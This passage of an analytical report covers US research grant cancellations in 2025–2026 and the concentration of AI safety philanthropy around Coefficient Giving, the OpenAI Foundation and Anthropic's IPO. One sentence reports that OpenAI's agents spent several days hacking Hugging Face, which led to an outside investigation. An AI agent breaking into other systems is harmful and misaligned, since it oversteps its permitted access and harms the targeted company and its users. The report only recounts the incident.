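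Support for agricultural research in both parties also helped the laboratories. Congress had set aside $72 million for the labs in fiscal 2025. When the administration asked Congress to cancel a large amount of foreign aid that summer, senators negotiated an exception for this money, according to Agri-Pulse's *State Department could restart Feed the Future labs*.

In February 2026 the State Department restored the funding with different conditions. It offered $64 million for up to seven laboratories, with the other $8 million going to the surviving one at Kansas State. The department's call, *Statement of Interest (SOI) Feed the Future Innovation Labs* (2026), still asked for research that would reduce hunger and poverty, but it also required projects to "directly benefit American safety, strength, and prosperity", for example by keeping crop diseases out of the United States or finding customers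 for American companies.

Researchers reacted in different ways, according to Agri-Pulse's *Universities grapple with new look Feed the Future grants* (2026). Hughes planned to keep his subject but justify it differently. Hershey makes chocolate in Pennsylvania from West African cocoa, so Hughes could present work on crop disease in Ghana as a benefit to an American company. Michael Carter, who studied markets and economic risk at the University of California, Davis, decided not to apply. His work was not tied to a single crop, and he thought it helped Americans only indirectly, by making other countries more stable.

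The State Department announced eight laboratories in October 2026, about 20 months after most of the old ones had stopped. According to Alwihda Info's *Le Département d'État américain lance huit nouveaux laboratoires pour la recherche agricole* (2026), they cover:

- soil fertility and fertilisers (Auburn)
- fruit, vegetables and other high-value crops (Florida)
- peanuts (Georgia)
- coffee and cacao (Hawaii)
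- cereals, and sustainable farming systems (two at Kansas State)
- fish (Mississippi State)
- animal health (Washington State)

The University of Georgia already had a peanut laboratory. The University of Florida, whose earlier laboratory studied livestock systems, will now look for crop threats in seven countries and try to contain them "before they impact American growers" (University of Florida, 2026). None of the eight laboratories is devoted to markets and economic risk.

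The new laboratories are fewer, but each may get at least as much money as the old ones did. The State Department planned to pay $20 million to $40 million per award over up to five years. The last grant for USAID's horticulture laboratory was $15 million over five years and could rise to $34.5 million, according to Devex's *When Feed the Future shut down, these researchers built something new*.

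Staff will be harder to restore. Some laboratories had lost their entire teams by early 2026. Carter said that his university's PhD programme had less than half as many students as the year before, partly because of uncertainty about Feed the Future. Vara Prasad, who ran the old laboratory on sustainable farming at Kansas State, told Sentient that he and his colleagues had expected the government to ask them to change their work to suit its agenda. Instead, it closed the laboratory and then held a competition for a new one, which Kansas State won. The government could have had its new agenda without losing so many people if it had changed the terms while the old grants were still running.

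### The NIH and NSF cancel grants by topic

The NIH and the NSF, unlike USAID, survived with most of their budgets. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut the NIH by about 40 per cent in 2026. But both agencies cancelled thousands of grants on subjects the administration disliked.

In February 2025 the NIH began searching its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion. It told staff to sort projects by how strong the link was. Projects entirely about diversity would lose their funding, while researchers whose projects had a weaker link could negotiate to remove the related part. The NIH also cancelled work on transgender health, vaccine hesitancy and covid. In April the NSF announced that it would no longer support research on misinformation or programmes that favoured particular groups, and many of the grants it then cancelled were for science education.

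The administration cancelled or froze other grants because of the institution that held them. It cut off money to Columbia and Harvard over their handling of antisemitism and campus protests, so a cancer researcher at either university could lose a grant for reasons unrelated to their research. Columbia agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million and accept conditions on how it was run, and recovered most of its grants. The agreement shows how much power a dominant funder of a university's science can have over the whole university. Harvard sued and won in a federal court that September.

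The NIH cancelled or froze about 5,800 grants during 2025, and the NSF about 2,000, according to outside trackers. The agencies restored many of them after lawsuits and settlements, but roughly 2,600 were still without funding at the end of the year. The NIH's terminations between February and August affected 383 clinical trials with more than 74,000 participants.

Grantees did well in the lower courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the NIH had acted illegally and ordered it to restore hundreds of grants. The same month a judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

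In August the Supreme Court narrowed what such lawsuits could achieve. It decided by five votes to four that Young probably had no authority to order the NIH to pay, because disputes over grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority left in place his ruling against the policy behind the terminations. The claims court can usually award money but not order an agency to revive a grant. A laboratory that wins there after two years may therefore receive the money after the staff who would have done the work have left.

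In December 2025 the NIH settled part of the case by agreeing to reconsider applications it had shelved or rejected under the disputed policy. The states won their further ruling in Massachusetts in July 2026. Court victories have restored a good deal of money, but a researcher whose university or state did not sue could have the same complaint and get none of it.

Evidence about careers is still weak. Three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* in March 2025 said they were thinking of leaving the United States. Worried scientists are more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider leaving never go. The cuts to training are more certain. The NIH ended several programmes that helped students from under-represented groups enter science, and some universities admitted fewer doctoral students or withdrew offers.

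### Why the choice of subjects matters

Suppose a funder supports ten topics with $10 million each and wants to save $10 million. It could take $1 million from every topic. If its reviewers judge well, each topic loses its weakest projects and all ten survive. Or it could stop funding one topic, which would lose its best projects along with its worst. Only the second cut deliberately changes the field's agenda.

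Ending all funding for a topic is also harder to reverse than a partial cut. A topic that loses a tenth of its funding still has people who can teach students and review proposals. If it loses everything, its specialists move to other subjects or jobs, and a later government that wants to revive the topic may find few qualified applicants.

A ban on certain topics also gives researchers a reason to change their subject, or at least their wording, whereas the best response to an equal cut to every topic is to write a better proposal. Nobody knows exactly which subjects are banned, so cautious researchers will probably avoid neighbouring ones too. Officials applying the Mansfield Amendment had the same trouble deciding which projects were military enough. If Myers is right, many established scientists would rather reword a proposal, as Hughes planned to do, than start a new line of research,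 so the research agenda may change more slowly than grant titles suggest.

The cuts of 2025 fell unevenly across the NIH. By early April, the institute for minority health had lost about 30 per cent of its funding, a larger share than any other institute. The terminations might have had no noticeable effect on a scientist studying protein structure.

The administration also tried measures that affected every subject. In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would add no more than 15 per cent to each university grant for overheads such as buildings and administration, but the courts blocked this limit. Later that year the White House told the NIH to pay for many new grants in full at the start. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from the first year's budget, enough to start five such grants under the old system. This reduces the number of new grants in every subject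 until the NIH finishes paying for grants it made under the old system.

Even a cut like this somewhat changes what gets researched. Someone starting a first laboratory needs a new grant, while an established scientist may have several years left on an old one. Researchers in applied subjects can also seek company funding more easily than those in basic ones.

### What researchers did after earlier cuts

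*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, measures what happens when federal money for a narrow subject suddenly falls. It uses records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, linked to tax records, patents and biomedical publications.

Each federal research programme has a code, such as the one for cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues looked for codes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in a single year and later recovered, with no big changes in the two years before. They found 61. A fall that soon reverses is more likely to come from a budget dispute in Washington than from the subject running out of good ideas. They then compared about 1,300 people who had got most of their money from these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such fall. Their equation is

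$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Post}_{it} + \delta_p + \eta_{udt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is an outcome for person $i$ in year $t$, such as the number of papers, and $\text{Post}_{it}$ is 1 in the years after that person's programme was cut. The term $\delta_p$ accounts for differences between the lead researchers on the grants, $\eta_{udt}$ for anything that affected a whole university department in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The effect of the cut is $\beta$. The estimates for funding and publications also account for differences between individuals.

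| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| The researcher's federal funding | Down 28% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Total funding | Down 14% |
| Publications | Down 15% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled, from 0.23% |
| Chance of founding or joining a new high-tech company | Down about 80%, from 0.23% |
| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30%, from 50% |

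Most of the extra patents were of low quality, and the lost papers were disproportionately basic, much-cited ones. Companies usually want to own the results of research they pay for, and of the patents that went to companies, over 40 per cent went to one that funded research at the university. Federal grants seldom give the funder ownership of the results, so researchers can publish them or use them to start their own companies. Switching to private money therefore kept some research going but made its results less open.

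Funding for the programmes recovered in less than three years, but by then students had moved to other projects and teams had found other funders. The affected researchers' own federal funding stayed low for longer. Babina and colleagues found effects only among researchers who had not recently won a grant, since recent winners didn't need new money during the shortage. The fall in publications appeared in the second or third year and is less certain than the other results. If the 2025 cuts work similarly, their effect on publications would not start to show until 2027 or 2028.

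Tham and colleagues, who studied the milder problem of late NIH grants, also found that about 70 per cent of the graduate students and postdocs whom a delay pushed out of US employment left the country. People from abroad were about half as likely as Americans to lose their US employment, perhaps because their visas depended on it, but nearly all of those who did lose it left.

Most of the people who lost their jobs also left research. They became 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year, and 96 per cent of the trainees published less than before. The few faculty members who left their jobs kept publishing at about the same rate. A country that delays grants therefore mostly loses researchers at the start of their careers, and few of them continue as scientists in other countries.

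### From a partial cut to a full collapse

These studies probably understate what happens when a dominant funder disappears, because both compare people who lost money with people who didn't in a country where most research funding continued. A researcher whose programme was cut could apply to another agency or a company, or join a colleague's project. In a collapse, everyone in the field looks for new money at the same time. A far larger share of the workforce left science after the Russian collapse that Ganguli studied than after late NIH grants.

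Private funding could not grow enough to fill such a gap. The researchers in Babina and colleagues' data got about 80 per cent of their money from federal agencies and 13 per cent from private sources, so private funders would have to give about seven times as much as before to replace all the federal money. After the cuts they gave 29 per cent more, and only in fields where they were already active. Subjects with no commercial use would do worse than that average increase, as the unfinished HIV prevention products did.

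The earlier cases are probably a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. Junior researchers will probably leave first, and the remaining funders will have more say over what those who stay study. Much depends on who those funders are. American universities shifted toward patents because companies supplied the new money. Foundations replaced part of USAID's money for household surveys, and the survey data is still free.

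A second grant also protects a laboratory less when the government cuts grants by subject than it did when the NIH paid late. In 2025, a second grant would not have saved a laboratory if both were for transgender health, and a third from the NSF might not have helped much either.

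## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

The grant cancellations of 2025 probably did little direct harm to AI safety research, because most of its money comes from philanthropists and AI companies. The field's philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. More than half of that should come from Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

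### Philanthropic funders

Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its staff think AI may transform society within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to grow now so they can use the new money well.

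The table uses estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants. Many of them are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
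| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | Various | About $20 million | About $20 million |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. The bulletin's forecast for Longview is extrapolated by doubling a six-month rise in its total giving on AI. Longview's website put that total at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, a rise of $177 million.

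The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press). By early December it had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese account of its tax filing (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*). But much of this money is not for AI safety. For example, more than $125 million will pay for scientific datasets for medical research (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

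The OpenAI Foundation's safety work is part of its AI resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. For AI models themselves, the foundation wants to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing safety problems. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

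The other funders have narrower interests. Macroscopic focuses on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare (whether AI systems could be harmed in ways that matter morally). Schmidt Sciences supports academic research, and most of its AI money goes to useful applications rather than safety. Tallinn wants some of his money to support restrictions on AI, including speed limits and off-switches.

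### Coefficient's share

Some of the money in the table appears twice. Lightcone Commons gets part of its budget from Moskovitz and Tallinn, and Coefficient has funded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started making small grants in 2026. Another small funder makes some of its grants through Manifund. The next table shows the effect of this double counting and of treating the two biggest forecasts more sceptically.

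| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all funders | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2026, all forecasts correct | 56% | 2.7 |
| 2026, without Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund | 57% | 2.6 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation and with only what Longview gave by June | 75% | 1.7 |

Coefficient's share in 2026 is between 56 and 75 per cent, and the effective number of philanthropic funders is between 1.7 and 2.7. These ranges depend far more on the forecasts than on double counting, which has only a minor effect. The last row is deliberately pessimistic, since Longview will have given something after June. However, Longview and Coefficient both advise rich donors, so both might count the same gift.

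Coefficient's figure consists of commitments, some of which it will pay over two or three years, so its share of what researchers spend in 2026 could be lower.

The earlier list of donors for 2023 totaled about $90 million, with an effective number of about 2.6 donors. The two lists don't cover exactly the same funders, but the field's philanthropic budget has grown about twentyfold and is not noticeably less concentrated.

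The OpenAI Foundation is the only obvious candidate to replace Coefficient within a year or two. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But the bulletin counts only two people there who work on AI safety grants, compared with about 70 at Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that most of this money is held up because very few advisers can find and check projects. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but a foundation with two specialists would still struggle to take over hundreds of grants, so Coefficient is a dominant funder in the full sense.

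Losing the dominant funder would affect most of the field's non-profits. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that 80,000 Hours and most organisations on its job board rely largely on grants.

### Companies and governments

AI companies do not publish what they spend on their safety teams. The earlier estimate of about $32 million a year for four companies is surely far too low now, because the companies have grown so much since. Their spending on in-house safety work could easily rival the philanthropic total, but there is no good way to check.

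Pay is one sign of the gap between non-profits and the leading AI companies. Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the money as a way to get closer to an even footing with those companies. Resolution plans to pay well above the norm for universities and non-profits, but says it still won't match the shares the companies offer employees.

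Companies also support some outside research, usually on a small scale. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI start-up Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service. The research must concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits might cover the computing for an experiment, but a laboratory couldn't use them to pay a student.

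Among governments, Britain has the clearest programme. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce and employs its own researchers. In July 2025 it started the Alignment Project, which funds outside work on making AI systems follow human intentions. The institute later announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, roughly 2 per cent of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone.

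The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences as well as British and Canadian public bodies. A researcher who wants to avoid company money could therefore still receive some through a government grant.

### How Coefficient shapes the agenda

The most visible method is a request for proposals, in which a funder lists the questions it wants people to study. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in 2025 for a list of technical topics. Its starting point was the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* invited AI governance work that would reduce catastrophic risks.

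Other funders also issue calls for proposals, but Coefficient can afford far more of them than anyone else. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to *Event Recap*, Ohio State's account of a session introducing its faculty to Schmidt's and Coefficient's programmes. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic's help, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

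It is less clear how much these calls change what established researchers do. A typical academic grant is modest. For example, two Canadian professors got $412,500 over two years for work on the safety of AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Myers's results for biomedicine suggest that such sums mainly attract people whose interests are already close to the topic. AI research may be easier to redirect, since a new project often needs computing time rather than a new laboratory, but nobody has measured this the way Myers did.

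Coefficient probably has more influence through the organisations it creates or enlarges. Its grant to Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving, is its largest ever for AI safety and exceeds what Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund together expect to give in 2026. Resolution will get $108 million in any case, and a further $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Irving wants teams of researchers to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start.

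The $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so by funding one organisation, Coefficient has also chosen who will award some of the field's next grants.

Grant decisions can be very quick. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is starting an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Grantees wait less as a result, but fewer people are in a position to object.

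In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* argues that AI needs a safety system similar to those in aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Coefficient offers founders early funding and particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies.

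To limit the number of proposals, Coefficient Giving automatically rejects those not directly about catastrophic risks from AI. This rule would probably exclude even an excellent proposal to study bias in hiring software. The rule is reasonable for a funder that cares most about catastrophes, but when that funder supplies more than half of a field's money, it comes close to defining what counts as AI safety.

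Coefficient Giving can fairly argue that it doesn't simply dictate the agenda, because it can only fund work that competent people offer to do. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that Coefficient and other funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy advice in neglected countries and better security software for AI developers. Tailwind is partly an attempt to fix this.

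The clearest evidence of Coefficient's power is that its trouble hiring grantmakers slowed technical AI safety research. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held this funding back for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people with the right technical knowledge, though Favaloro added that his team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for money. In a field with several large funders, one organisation's hiring problems would hardly matter.

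### Good Ventures leaves several causes

Donors can overrule the people who assess their grants. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop supporting several small causes through Open Philanthropy, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and the moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz explained that supporting unusual causes took up his and Tuna's attention and hurt their reputations, as well as costing money.

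The sums were small for Good Ventures, which remained very rich, but Open Philanthropy had been a main source of support for some of these topics. Like the NIH's cancellations, these cuts were made by topic rather than across all grants.

Other donors now fund research on digital minds. Longview runs a fund for the subject, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare. Neither Good Ventures' reasons for not funding the topic nor the topic's quality had changed much by the time they stepped in. The research found new funding because other donors existed and were willing to pay for work on a strange topic.

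### Coefficient asks for other funders

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had too much influence. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asked others to correct the two organisations' blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable, and was still catching up. In the meantime the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller donor, had independently paid for some of this work.

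The statement also says that Good Ventures turns down some outstanding projects. For example, it may not be a good fit for conservative groups working on AI policy. A donor's identity matters politically in other ways too. A European advocacy group is more credible if its money comes from Europe, and another billion dollars from Coefficient would not give it that credibility.

Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. This creates an unofficial matching scheme. If a grantee will take at most a fraction $c$ of its budget from Coefficient, each dollar from somebody else lets Coefficient add

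$$\frac{c}{1-c}$$

dollars. With a limit of one half, a new outside dollar brings in another dollar from Coefficient. But the arithmetic also works in reverse. If an outside donor withdraws $1 million, a grantee that keeps to its limit has to give up $1 million from Coefficient as well. A rule meant to protect a group's independence can thus double the damage when a smaller funder fails.

Coefficient estimated that it could usually point outside donors to grants that would do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. It was trying to attract donors at the time, so the estimate may be too high. But if it is roughly right, the dominant funder was knowingly leaving a lot of unusually good work unfunded.

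Coefficient also said it advised more than 20 donors on AI safety. New donors who follow its advice make the field less vulnerable if Moskovitz and Tuna stop giving, but they do little to correct Coefficient's blind spots, because the same staff choose the projects. Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund help more with blind spots, since both advise donors independently.

If the forecasts are right, funders other than Coefficient will give about five times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient will give two and a half times as much. But most of the other funders' growth would come from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose forecasts are the least certain. Coefficient has also just become the sole funder of a very large new organisation.

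Some grantees have diversified their funding. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution says it will seek a mix of funders once it has results.

### Can the money be independent of AI companies?

Much of the new money that could make the field less dependent on Coefficient comes from AI companies' shares. Some critics think relying on this money would be worse, because they expect people who got rich from AI to favor work that AI companies can tolerate, such as model testing and technical alignment research, over campaigns to stop AI development.

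Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient under its former name, Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have large financial stakes in AI.

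These ties do not show why Coefficient turned Elmore down. Its staff might think that a campaign to pause AI will fail, or make governments less willing to listen to other safety advocates. People with research backgrounds may also find a research proposal easier to judge than a protest movement. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to compare the proposals Coefficient rejected with similar ones it accepted.

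Safety organisations can be biased towards Anthropic without anyone giving an order, because many of their staff share friends and a general outlook with its employees. Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models, which it revised in February 2026, require outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits most likely to do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore own no shares in Anthropic and still depend on donations from employees with large shareholdings.

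Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. He would still be glad to see Anthropic's employees donate money to improve an industry they understand.

Defenders of the current funders can point to awkward work that those funders have paid for. When OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient funds Redwood. Coefficient's grantmakers have recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which still published Elmore's accusation.

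Redwood's investigation is evidence against the charge that these funders only pay for flattering work. It is not evidence against the charge that they neglect campaigns against AI development, since OpenAI invited Redwood in and the work was technical. Tallinn's priorities are better evidence on that point, because they include speed limits, veto committees and legal liability for AI developers, and it would be odd to call that an industry agenda. Opponents of AI development can therefore find money for their campaigns, but from a much smaller pool. Tallinn's fund expects to give about $30 million in 2026, or 3 per cent of Coefficient's total, and only part of it will go to such efforts.

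Coefficient, which invests in some companies as well as making grants, has dealt with one narrower conflict of interest. In October 2026 it promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If those companies do well, the profits will buy mosquito nets rather than add to Coefficient's own budget.

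### What recipients refuse

Recipients can also protect themselves by turning money down. Their rules on what to refuse differ a lot, according to Transformer. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has one of the strictest policies.

| Recipient | What it does | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what AI models can do | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
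| Tarbell Center | Supports journalism about AI | Refuses money from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and currently from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Publishes data on AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on donations from these companies' employees |

METR says that it has usually been stricter than its policy, and that it has declined donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. It has more reason than most to be careful, because its findings can embarrass the companies it tests. Epoch's work depends less on passing judgement, but companies that sell AI have an interest in how a widely used source describes AI progress, so Epoch's readers have some reason to want to know who pays for it.

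The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has no written policy on donations from Anthropic's employees, but that isn't evidence that it is friendly to the company. MIRI wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, and the publication Transformer expects it to receive little of the employees' money anyway. A written policy matters more for organisations that are likely to be offered a lot.

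A group that refuses money from AI companies has fewer possible donors and may end up relying more on Coefficient. In May 2026, a testing organisation that wanted no money from AI companies and no more than half its budget from one source would have had to raise at least half its budget from a handful of funders much smaller than Coefficient. Coefficient plans to give Epoch $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four, which suggests how hard it can be for other funders to match it.

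The rules also work best when the donor is easy to identify. Coefficient now runs funds that other people can join, and invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year. If an AI company executive gave through one of these funds, METR might receive some of the money without knowing whose it was. A policy written for companies and their staff also may not settle whether to accept grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls an AI company.

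## What a fall in AI shares would do to AI safety funding

A research group that refuses money from AI companies can still depend on their share prices. Several of the field's largest donors hold shares in companies that develop advanced AI, so one bad year on the stock market could shrink several budgets at once.

### Funders with the same shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz said that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. If the shares fall,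 the non-profit will have less to give from any it still holds. The couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check its tax return to see how many shares it holds or whether it has sold any.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic's announcement also listed Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, among the investors. Any of them may have sold shares since, so their exposure today may differ.

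Tallinn's giving has also depended on cryptocurrency. In an overview of his 2023 donations, he wrote that he had promised to give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, so the promised minimum would halve if that price halved. The minimum came to $23.8 million, and he gave $44 million.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is the most concentrated. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). The foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, but that figure also includes rights to further shares. Neither figure is a market price, because OpenAI is not yet listed on a stock exchange.

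Much of the money the field expects in the next few years depends on the same companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His forecast assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan, who reported the forecast, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This fits the forecast, but most of the money safety groups spent in 2026 came from fortunes made before Anthropic was founded.

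### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50, then fell as investors sold technology shares generally. Five days later they were below $83, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

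All seven Anthropic co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The table shows how that value would have changed with the share price.

| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
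| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $119 billion |
| Week of 23 November, lowest | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $163 billion |

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the price for 20 November. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the next two, and its *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) gives the last. The shares rose another 4.1 per cent on 4 December, to about $126, if an AI-generated market report on a Chinese finance site is right (新浪财经, *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？*, 2026).

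Between the low and the 3 December close, the pledge's value rose by about $64 billion, roughly 35 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But the founders can give the money to any cause, and one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. The pledge is also not legally binding.

Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The company has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use, and says its safety research will mostly continue inside the company, according to Olson. The fund may therefore give little to outside safety groups.

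Anthropic's 5,300 employees could be more important for the field. The company matches their gifts of equity with shares of its own, and early employees could get three for one. Both the gift and the match therefore lose value if the share price falls. If an employee gives a charity $1 million in shares and Anthropic adds another $1 million, a 60 per cent fall before the charity sells would cost it $1.2 million.

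Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restrictions end in stages, according to MarketWatch's account of the prospectus. Directors, officers, and current and former staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. About 1.3 billion more, some of them owned by business partners, become available in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion follow after the annual results. Some employees can therefore donate already, but most of the expected money will depend on the share price for months. If many people sell as soon as they can, they may also push the price down.

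The money might not reach safety groups even if the share price holds. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic employees may not want to fund people who believe this, and some of those people would refuse the money.

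### Five funders that act like one

A field with several funders is safer than a field with one because funders usually have bad years at different times. This advantage shrinks if their wealth depends on the same shares.

Suppose $n$ funders each supply an equal part of a field's budget, and their giving is equally volatile. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their giving is unrelated and 1 if it always rises and falls together. Variance measures how widely an amount swings around its average. Compared with a field that gets the same budget from one such funder, the variance of total funding is

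$$V = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r$$

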